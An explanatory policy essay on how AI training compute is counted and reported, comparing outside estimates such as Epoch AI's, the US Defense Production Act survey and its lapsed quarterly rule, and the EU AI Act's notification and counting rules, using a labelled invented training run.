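# Mandatory reporting of AI training compute and researchers' access to the data

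## What training compute is and who knows the figures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the largest models have taken more than 10^25 of them. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a company can roughly estimate the amount before training begins. Legislators have therefore used it to identify models that deserve scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold, an amount above which a legal duty applies, at 10^25 FLOP, and several American measures have used 10^26.

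The resulting duty is often mandatory reporting, which means the company must give information to a public body, whether or not the public ever sees it. The public usually doesn't, and researchers outside government still rely on estimates for the largest models. How reliable those estimates are depends on how the compute is counted.

### Two ways to count one run

A hypothetical company trains a language model on 3 × 10^13 tokens, the word fragments that software splits text into. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning it has many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token. It has 10^12 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, of which 2 × 10^11 are active for each token.

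One way to count starts from the architecture. As a token passes forward through the network, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

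The other way starts from the machines. Suppose the company ran 30,000 chips for 35 days, each with a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Large runs fall well short of the rated speed, because chips wait on memory and on one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for a database of AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, gives 30 to 50% as the typical utilisation. At 40%, with 86,400 seconds in a day:

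30,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 35 × 86,400 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The run exceeds a threshold of 10^25 and falls short of one of 10^26.

The two results agree because the example uses convenient numbers. Mistakes are easy to make with real models, and some are large enough to change a model's legal position. Someone who multiplied by all 10^12 parameters instead of only the active ones would get 1.8 × 10^26 and put the run above both thresholds. Many chips multiply and add in a single fused step. Epoch AI counts that step as two operations, so a company that counted it as one would report half the figure. A chip's rated speed also depends on the number format. For one model, MedBERT, missing information about the format and the chip's special circuits makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of four. Utilisation has a smaller effect, since assuming anything from 30 to 50% puts the example run between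 2.7 and 4.5 × 10^25.

### What belongs in the count

The count so far covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In a joint 2025 post, Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind estimated that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and that other training compute has grown since then.

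Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. For R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, this stage took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. For a model called phi-4, writing it took the equivalent of about a quarter of the pre-training budget. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", so some of the compute behind the student's abilities went into training the teacher. Companies also train models that they discard and run experiments to find good settings, and this work can take more compute than the final run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes IBM's own breakdown of the $10 million it spent on its Granite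 3 8B model, of which $2 million went to the final pre-training run.

Here is the invented run again, with additions. The first two borrow the proportions of R1-Zero and phi-4; the other two are made up.

| Component | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.7 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data | 0.9 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
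| Training the teacher model | 6.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Abandoned runs and experiments | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

Without a rule on what to include, the company could truthfully report any figure from 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 for the same model.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that a developer should count all the technical computation it uses for a project, including preparing data, training teacher models and working on branches it later discards. They allow two exemptions. The first is for open models and datasets that the developer got free from others, partly because nobody can reconstruct what went into them. (A regulator might still count whatever the developer released in, say, the previous six months, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and subtract it from the total.) The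 second is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material from the data or testing for dangers to national security, so that developers are not penalised for caution.

The developer would justify these exemptions in an itemised report that others can audit. It could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, for instance when it buys answers from another company's closed model. Casper and his co-authors want separate thresholds for cost and compute because a developer can substitute one for the other, for example by paying people a lot to write data, which uses no compute, instead of generating it cheaply with a lot of compute. They also want the thresholds and accounting standards revised regularly.

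Casper and colleagues found only one earlier set of guidelines, published in 2024 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. These guidelines are narrower, counting end-to-end training but leaving out discarded branches and repeated computations. Casper and colleagues regard that as a loophole. As an example, they cite DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct costs below $6 million for the model, but it had learned in part from a stronger DeepSeek model, R1, whose costs the company did not report. They conclude that the true cost was much greater. That may be too strong if the omitted cost was similar to the one-fifth share for R1-Zero, a sibling of R1.

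A wide count of training compute is harder to game but also harder to check. Anyone who knows the number of active parameters and training tokens can check the compute for a pre-training run with a one-line calculation, but a discarded branch leaves no trace in the finished model. The itemised report seems to me the most important part of the proposal for research, because researchers could add up the entries relevant to their question.

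Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers go further in their joint post, doubting that any total can do what legislators want it to do. One reason is that a FLOP in one stage of training adds more ability than a FLOP in another. OpenAI's o1-high probably took less than 10% more compute than GPT-4o, the model on which it was presumably built, but it scored 77% on a test of hard science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48%. (Some of that gain came from letting the model spend longer on each answer, which is not training.) Existing rules also tend to miss the compute used for the teacher behind a distilled model, or for the reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. Once a model is in use, its abilities also depend on tools such as web search or a coding environment, which add nothing to training compute.

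A wider count like the one Casper and his co-authors propose would include the missing categories, but it would not address the tools and would still add up operations of unequal worth. The post nevertheless sees some use in compute thresholds, because companies allocate compute before training, auditors can check it afterwards, the figures are comparable across organisations, and the most capable models will probably keep appearing where spending is highest. It recommends research into better metrics, more evaluation of what models can do, and regulation of applications or whole organisations. Google DeepMind is itself subject to such rules, so there is reason to read the last recommendation with some care, though the technical points don't depend on it.

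### Who still publishes

In the annual Foundation Model Transparency Index, academics score AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. In the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues found that two of 13 companies, IBM and Writer (which sells AI to businesses), published the compute used in the final training run of their flagship model. They were also the only two to publish a figure that included research and development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney met none of the nine criteria on compute. Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI met one each, by stating that they used their own computing clusters. DeepSeek gave no total but disclosed the hardware and duration of the final run, which is most of what an outsider needs for the second method of counting.

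IBM and Writer each put the cost of its model at $10 million or less, so neither trains at close to the largest scale. The models that probably used the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, are the ones whose developers disclose the least about it. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in compute have come to see it as a competitive advantage worth hiding.

It is harder to say how fast disclosure has declined. The average score over all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but only nine questions stayed the same and several became stricter, so the two averages are not directly comparable. There is better evidence from AI21 Labs, which reported a training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. The number of companies willing to write a report for the Index also fell, from 14 to seven.

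Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers more models and reaches a similar result. It draws on Epoch AI's list of notable models as of February 2026, which includes 95 releases from 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models, which removes the inputs to both methods of counting. The report also states without qualification that American models have not directly reported their training compute in recent years. IBM and Writer, both American, are exceptions, but the statement fits what the Transparency Index shows for the large developers. None of the five Frontier Model Forum members in that index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published its training compute.

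### How outsiders fill the gap

Most public training compute figures for the largest models trace back to Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, its database covers more than 3,700 machine-learning models from 1950 onwards. Epoch AI uses the developer's published compute figure if there is one. Otherwise, its staff prefer to calculate the number of operations from the model's architecture and training data, and use hardware details if that information is missing. For example, OpenAI mentioned that training its 2020 model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 chip-days on a known type of chip. Epoch AI assumed a number format and 30% utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

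Developers of today's closed models publish neither set of details, but Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores. Its staff collect models whose compute is known, fit a curve for each benchmark that relates score to compute, and read off the compute that corresponds to the closed model's scores. They then combine the results across benchmarks with whatever is known about the developer's hardware. The method assumes that the closed model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curves. If it does so more efficiently, the estimate will be too high. Using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute would also be circular, so Epoch AI warns users to leave them out of such studies. Many researchers want compute data for that purpose, and these estimates cannot meet that need for closed models.

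Each entry carries a confidence label, which stands for a 90% range: a factor of 3 either way for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". The label reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its label indicates. If the invented run were real and Epoch AI's central estimate were exactly right, a "confident" label would mean a range from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26. A "likely" label would widen the range to between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^26, and the reader could no longer tell whether the model was below both thresholds, between them or above both. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and the duration, is labelled "speculative".

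Evidence about companies' total compute is somewhat firmer. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You starts from OpenAI's own statement that its data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and estimates that the 2025 capacity was equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. For Anthropic, he has to rely on press reports of spending and an internal OpenAI memo about the company. These totals combine training with research and with running finished models for customers, so they give an upper limit on the compute a company could have used for one training run, but little indication of how much it did use. According to the same article, Epoch AI has "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025".

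### What the figures are for

The most familiar use of compute estimates is to track growth. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs grows by a factor of four to five each year. Over several years, a trend that steep holds even if estimates for single models are off by a factor of three, provided that the errors do not all drift in one direction. But if growth had slowed to threefold in the past year, estimates this rough might not show it for some time.

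Estimates of algorithmic progress are more fragile. They measure how much less compute a model needs to reach a given score than an earlier model needed. Suppose the earlier model took 10^25 FLOP and the later one 10^24, a tenfold gain. If the later figure is uncertain by a factor of three either way, the gain could range from about threefold to thirtyfold.

Forecasters use the figures to project how many models a given threshold will cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81 (90% intervals). If the threshold instead moved with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, the median would stay at 14 to 16. Epoch AI has made its own projection from trends in investment and in how much compute goes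 to the largest runs, and applied it to three scenarios.

These figures matter to lawmakers because the threshold they choose roughly determines how many models and companies a law covers. Researchers already use both fixed and moving thresholds to classify models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines large-scale models by a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and frontier models as those that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released.

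### Reporting, disclosure and access

Discussions of AI transparency often confuse three arrangements: reporting to a public body, public disclosure, and restricted research access. If the company behind the invented run had to report its figure of 3.6 × 10^25 to a regulator, the officials who handle the file would learn the number, but a university researcher would still have only the same wide range as before. Public disclosure happens only when the company or the regulator publishes the figure. Under restricted research access, the figure stays confidential, but approved researchers may work with it under set conditions, for example in a secure room where staff check every result before it leaves.

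The Transparency Index measures only public disclosure, so a company that scores zero on compute may still have given a government all its compute figures. Wan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires little public-facing transparency from model developers in particular. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider shift in voluntary commitments and recent laws toward disclosure "behind closed doors", and argues that private disclosure cannot create the trust and accountability that publication does.

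That argument concerns the public, but what researchers need depends on their question. An official who wants to know how many models a new threshold would cover can work from confidential reports. Researchers studying growth or algorithmic progress need exact figures for many models but don't have to publish them, so restricted access could be enough, as long as the published totals don't reveal any one company's figures. When researchers check a claim about one named model, readers can verify the answer only if that model's figure is public.

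## The US survey of AI developers under the Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the largest models report to the federal government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President act to keep American industry ready to supply the national defence. Over the next fifteen months, the Commerce Department ran one mandatory survey and proposed a permanent quarterly version before President Trump revoked the order.

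### The order and the first survey

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and how they protected the training process and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (networked machines able to work together on one training run) had to report its location and total computing power.

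The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by whether it performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. This is hard to judge before a model exists. Until the Secretary set technical conditions, the order relied on compute. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered any cluster in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

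The order required reports on computing clusters to include their computing power. It used a model's training compute only to determine who had to report, and did not list it among the required items.

The Secretary had 90 days, and on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls and surveys defence suppliers. In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the Bureau called the survey a "pilot survey" but did not mention how many companies had received it.

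Complaints from SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, give some idea of the survey's questions. In its *Response to RIN 0694-AJ55* (2024), SIIA asked the Bureau to revisit the benchmarks it collected and its questions on dangerous capabilities, to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development, and to stop overstating the role of external evaluators. SIIA also mentioned that members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed on principles for counting compute only after the survey went out. If the answers include compute figures, the companies may have counted compute in different ways.

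### How quarterly reporting would have worked

The survey covered a single point in time, but on 11 September 2024 the Bureau proposed, in the Federal Register (2024), to add a section 702.7 to its survey regulations and collect reports every quarter. A company would have to notify the Bureau if it conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if it acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster with connections above 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. It would also have to report plans to do either within six months. The proposal dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, so a company could not have avoided reporting just by splitting tightly linked machines between two sites. The Bureau left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

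The proposal settled one of the counting problems in the previous section's invented training run by counting a fused step as two operations. It was less clear about which computation to add up. The Bureau defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and its examples included pre-training and reinforcement learning. Those two stages of the invented run total 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, if they count as a single run. The company would presumably have left out the synthetic data and the teacher model, because the new model learns nothing while another model writes its data or trains. Each abandoned run would have counted as a separate run. The company would therefore have had no training run to report, although the widest count of its compute came to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

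The invented company's cluster would also have been too small to report. The threshold corresponds to 100,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations per second, and the company had 30,000. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold needs 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The company's cluster could do the same in about 96 days, in which case the company would have had to report the run but not the cluster. The Bureau did not specify a number format for the cluster threshold, so a company whose chips run twice as fast in a less precise format might have reached it with 50,000 chips.

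Companies would have had to email notifications on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. If the rule had taken effect, a company planning a large training run for September 2025 might have gone through the following sequence. The time limits come from the proposal, but the dates on which the Bureau acts are invented.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April | The company notifies the Bureau of the planned run, along with anything else planned up to 15 October |
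| 1 May | The Bureau sends detailed questions |
| 31 May | The company's answers are due (30 days) |
| 10 June | The Bureau returns the answers as incomplete |
| 24 June | The full answers are due (14 days) |
| 1 July | The Bureau asks for clarification |
| 8 July | The company's reply is due (7 days, unless the Bureau extends it) |
| 15 July | The next quarterly notification is due |

After its last notification of a large run or cluster, a company would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. If the last notification came on 15 October 2025, the confirmations would have run from January 2026 to July 2027. They would have helped anyone analysing the data distinguish a company with no large run from one that failed to file.

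The questions had to cover the topics listed in the executive order, which were training activities and their security, ownership and protection of the weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. The required topics did not include the exact compute of a training run or the capacity of a cluster. The list was open-ended, so the Bureau could have asked for both, but the regulation guaranteed only that officials would learn which companies were above a threshold. The regulation also covered only "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under American law and anyone located in the country, so the data would not have included a Chinese developer training in China.

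The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or 83 per quarter.

### Who could see the answers

The answers to the January 2024 survey are confidential under section 705(d) of the Act, and the quarterly reports would have been too. That section, part of the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, covers information that the President deems confidential or that a company asks the government to keep confidential. Nobody may publish or disclose this information unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense".

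To put this into practice, the Bureau adopted a regulation, 15 CFR 702.3 (Federal Register, 2015), under which it treats every survey answer as confidential, whether or not the company asks. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the Bureau, holds the President's delegated power to release information. Anyone convicted of wilfully disclosing an answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

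A company that wilfully refuses to answer faces the same maximum penalty. The Bureau can also issue a subpoena and have a court enforce it. The fine would mean little to a company that trains models at this scale, so the court order and the possible prison term matter more.

The law is less clear about who inside the government may see the answers. The order required companies to inform "the Federal Government", and the Bureau often runs surveys at the request of other agencies, such as the Defense Department. Section 705(d) has no provision on sharing between agencies. It once had a paragraph about data from a 1950s price-control office. That paragraph barred disclosure to other federal agencies, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department, until Congress deleted it in 1992.

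Section 705(d) restricts disclosure of a company's data but not its use. Under statistical confidentiality, an agency may use a company's data only for statistics and never against the company. The Act has no such rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security also enforces export controls. On a page about another industry survey, the Bureau assured organisations that their answers would not affect their eligibility for government funding. That assurance covers only one use in one survey, and a company might reasonably want more before handing over its training plans.

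Section 705(d) does not mention totals, so it is uncertain whether the Bureau could have published them. The same page describes the forecasts in that survey as intended "for aggregate, statistical purposes", so the Bureau does combine answers, at least internally. A total from 15 or fewer respondents can reveal a single company's figure, as a later section explains.

Neither the proposed rule nor the accompanying announcement included any totals from the AI survey. The estimate of zero to 15 companies is so wide that the Bureau could have made it without a survey. Although officials had compelled developers to report more than seven months before the proposal, the Bureau publicly relied on an outside estimate, from an April 2024 article by Epoch AI, to support its claim that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

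The Act and the Bureau's regulations gave researchers outside government no way to get the data. Neither contains a procedure for approving research projects or for letting researchers analyse the answers under supervision. The Under Secretary could release information only by finding that secrecy harmed the national defence, and a study's scientific value was not sufficient grounds by itself. A company could still publish its own figures, because section 705(d) protects what the government obtained.

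### What the commenters wanted

The Bureau took public comments until 11 October 2024. Trade associations mostly accepted that companies would have to report, but argued about how often. In *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), CCIA, an association of computer and internet companies, called for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions. SIIA also preferred one or two reports a year. In *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce recommended annual reports.

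All three considered the estimate of 333 hours too low. The Chamber pointed out that a report would need staff from the teams responsible for computing infrastructure, model evaluation, legal matters and forecasting customers' demand for compute. It also called 333 hours the maximum per company, but that is the lowest average in the Bureau's range, based on dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours. Their case is plausible, since a company could spend most of a quarter answering questions before the next notification was due, but they represent the industry that would have had to report, and none gave its own estimate or any supporting figures.

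They also pointed out that the Bureau's proposal did not make clear whether a company must describe a cluster again every quarter for as long as the cluster keeps running. CCIA suggested letting companies simply confirm that nothing had changed.

The associations wanted more confidentiality than the proposal offered. CCIA and the Chamber asked for an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records, and SIIA asked the Bureau to clarify whether there would be one. The Act already exempts confidential commercial information and records that certain other statutes protect, so an explicit exemption would mainly have added certainty. SIIA also objected to sending sensitive answers by email. If a company emails both an encrypted file and its password, an intruder in the recipient's inbox gets both. SIIA recommended a secure portal and isolated storage,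 which seems sensible for any regime that collects compute data.

CCIA and SIIA both wanted a consistent way to count compute and pointed to the Frontier Model Forum's principles. A common method would have made the figures comparable. But Casper and colleagues criticise the Forum's method as too narrow, so the government would have received consistent but incomplete figures.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, supported the rule and proposed additions to it. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the institute, proposed that the first report cover everything a company had done so far, and that companies report unexpected dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them. Red-team reports would include raw data, anomalous results and anonymised profiles of the testers, partly to expose conflicts of interest.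 Workers at AI companies would have a confidential way to tell the Bureau if their employer's report was misleading.

Chaudhry also wanted a registry of large collections of advanced chips. Chip-makers would report large sales, cloud companies would report the type and number of their chips, and developers would name the hardware used for each large training run. Officials could then compare a developer's account of its training with independent records of the machines. The check would be imperfect, because chip counts do not show how long or how efficiently the chips ran, but the proposed rule had no comparable check. None of the institute's five recommendations concerned publication or access for outside researchers.

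The Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology-policy think tank ITIF, saw value in collecting data on the AI industry but objected to using training compute to decide who must report. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, it argued that a model trained with a lot of compute may be harmless while a smaller one with better performance is dangerous. It wanted thresholds based on performance and updated as the technology changes, and cited the government's AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines for assessing risk by evaluating what a model can do.

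A performance threshold would have been hard to combine with the six-month look-ahead, because a company cannot test a model that does not exist yet. But a compute threshold would have caused problems for research as well as oversight. Studies of algorithmic progress need figures for the most efficient models, which are the most likely to fall below the threshold and be left out of the data.

The Center also worried about open-source projects, where many people contribute informally and it may be unclear who owns or possesses the weights. Possession is a fair concern, because anyone can download published weights. The burden on informal contributors is a weaker concern, because whoever conducted a training run would have had to report it, and few informal groups can pay for 10^26 operations.

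### Objections to using a defence law

Some critics wanted no rule. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called for the rule's withdrawal, arguing that it abused a Korean War-era law, would burden developers and would threaten their proprietary information. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, noted that the order was also motivated by wider concerns, including algorithmic discrimination and job losses. If those were the government's real concerns, it seems to have used a law about supplying the national defence as a convenient substitute for legislation that Congress had not passed.

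The Bureau answered that it needed the information for defence. It said that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that the government had to know whether American companies were developing suitable models, whether those models were reliable and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Red-team results would show what adversaries might do with the same technology. The Bureau could also cite section 705(a) of the Act, which lets the President require reports from "any person". Congress added in 2003 that this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Bureau and its predecessors had run such surveys since the mid-1980s.

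That is a good defence of the January 2024 survey, but the quarterly rule went further. When the Bureau adopted its survey regulations in 2015, it described surveys as "one-time exercises" to assess an industry or technology, whereas section 702.7 would have created a permanent reporting duty. The rule might well have survived in court, because the Act's wording does not limit the government to one report per company, but the Bureau's long history of surveys was a weaker precedent for it than it appears.

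The large trade associations did not contest the legal authority for the rule in their comments. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concluded from the published comments that a court challenge was unlikely and that the reporting requirements would remain unless the next administration repealed the rule.

### After the revocation

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The proposed rule never took effect. As of 20 July 2026, the part on industry surveys in eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of its trade regulations, still ended at section 702.6. The Bureau appears to have issued neither a final rule nor a formal notice of withdrawal, so it seems to have let the proposal lapse.

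It is harder to establish what happened to the survey answers. In September 2024 the Bureau planned to use them as a baseline, so that companies would report only additions and changes, but that purpose ended with the rule. The Bureau did not say in the proposal or the announcement how long it would keep the answers or which agencies had received them. Revoking the order did not open the answers to the public, because section 705(d) protects the confidentiality of information obtained under the Act.

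The Bureau could still send AI developers another survey without a new statute, because section 705 remains available while the Act is in force and for two years afterwards. The 2026 executive order on advanced models relies on voluntary oversight instead. The same confidentiality rule would apply to any new survey under section 705, so to see the responses, researchers would need either a change in the law or a finding by the Under Secretary that secrecy harms the national defence.

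## The EU AI Act: compute figures filed with the regulator

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the largest AI models to report how much compute they used for training. They file the figures with the European Commission's AI Office, which must by law keep them confidential. The abandoned American rule would have used compute to decide who had to report, without guaranteeing that officials learned the exact amount.

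### Which models the duty covers

The Act's strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks competently. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Such a model poses a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

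If a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities unless the developer can show otherwise. The European Commission can adjust this threshold, but it was still 10^25 FLOP in *Article 51*, a page of the Commission's online edition of the Act that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of Annex XIII include the model's size, its data and its training compute, which officials may estimate from the cost, duration or energy use of training. This power lets the EU cover the small, efficient models that worried the Center for Data Innovation, but only once officials have noticed them.

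The duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. A Chinese developer that sells access in the EU has to file, even if it trains in China. A model that its developer never offers in the EU, or uses only for its own research, will generally not appear in the Commission's records. Providers of models put on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The records therefore begin around the time that Epoch AI's data on closed models become sparse.

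### Filing the figure

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before pre-training starts. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, they should keep monitoring the total, because any later training by the same company counts towards the same model. A company that pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning a year later has to notify the Commission at that point.

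The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the company calculated it. Since the duty can apply before training begins, many of the filed figures are probably forecasts, and anyone studying them would need to know which ones.

The company can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Plans to reduce the model's risks do not help its case. A company that fails to notify can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for ignoring the American survey was $10,000.

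### What goes into the count

The Commission's general rule, with some large exceptions, is that a company should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including any compute used to directly update its parameters. The invented run from the first section would be counted as follows.

| Component | FLOP | Counts in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
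| Reinforcement learning | 0.7 × 10^25 | Yes, except for training a reward model |
| Synthetic data | 0.9 × 10^25 | Yes, unless the data are public |
| Training the teacher model | 6.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Abandoned runs and experiments | 2.0 × 10^25 | No, if they contributed only lessons for the staff |

The company would report 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. For the same model, the figure would apparently have been 4.3 × 10^25 under the American proposal and up to 1.3 × 10^26 under the wider method of Casper and colleagues.

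A company must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data it discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the company trains on the best ten, the company must count the compute for all 100. But it doesn't have to count the compute for synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because that data may be indistinguishable from other public material. A company could therefore lower its reported total by publishing its synthetic data.

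The exception for teacher models is larger. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher and 8 × 10^24 for a student, including the compute for generating text with the teacher, it may not have to notify the Commission of either model, provided it never puts the teacher on the market. The student is below the threshold, though the Commission could still designate it after noticing how capable it was.

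Companies may calculate compute from the chips used or from the model's architecture, the two methods described in the first section. The Commission offers the shortcut of six operations per parameter per token only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. All operations count equally, whatever the number format. Companies can leave out evaluations, red-teaming and calculations repeated to save memory. The Commission had to make its own estimates to justify the 10^23 criterion. For two of its eight unnamed example models, it took the chip-hours from the developer's model card and assumed 50% utilisation, much as Epoch AI does.

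The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the company's best judgement. A filed figure of 5.2 × 10^25 therefore means a value between 3.6 × 10^25 and 6.8 × 10^25, a wider range than the two significant figures suggest. This is still much more precise than Epoch AI's "confident" estimates. In the first section's example of a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, an error of up to 30% in the later model's figure would put the true gain between eightfold and 14-fold, instead of between threefold and 30-fold.

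The definition of training compute also changes at the 10^25 threshold. For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts the cumulative total. For other general-purpose models, it counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters, which excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. A dataset that combined the two measures would contain a small artificial jump at the threshold, which researchers would have to watch for.

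The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that counts compute differently risks enforcement action.

### What companies keep on file

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI must include training compute and energy use. Free and open-source models are exempt under certain conditions, unless they pose a systemic risk. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a company that does not know a model's energy consumption can base the figure on the computing resources used.

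The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025, offers companies a way to show that they comply. Most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Code's *Model Documentation Form* has separate boxes for the AI Office, for the national authorities that supervise AI in each member state, and for downstream developers, who build products on someone else's model. These are the entries that bear on compute:

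| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| How the company measured or estimated it | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days by type of chip | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | At least two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
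| Compute for running the model on a benchmark task | At least two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | The same range |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |

The AI Office could use these entries to check the compute total a company reports. The invented run used 30,000 chips for 35 days, or about 10^6 chip-days. At the full rated speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, the chips would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company reported only 1.5 × 10^25, its chips would have run at about 17% of their rated speed, well below the usual 30 to 50%, and officials would have reason to ask why.

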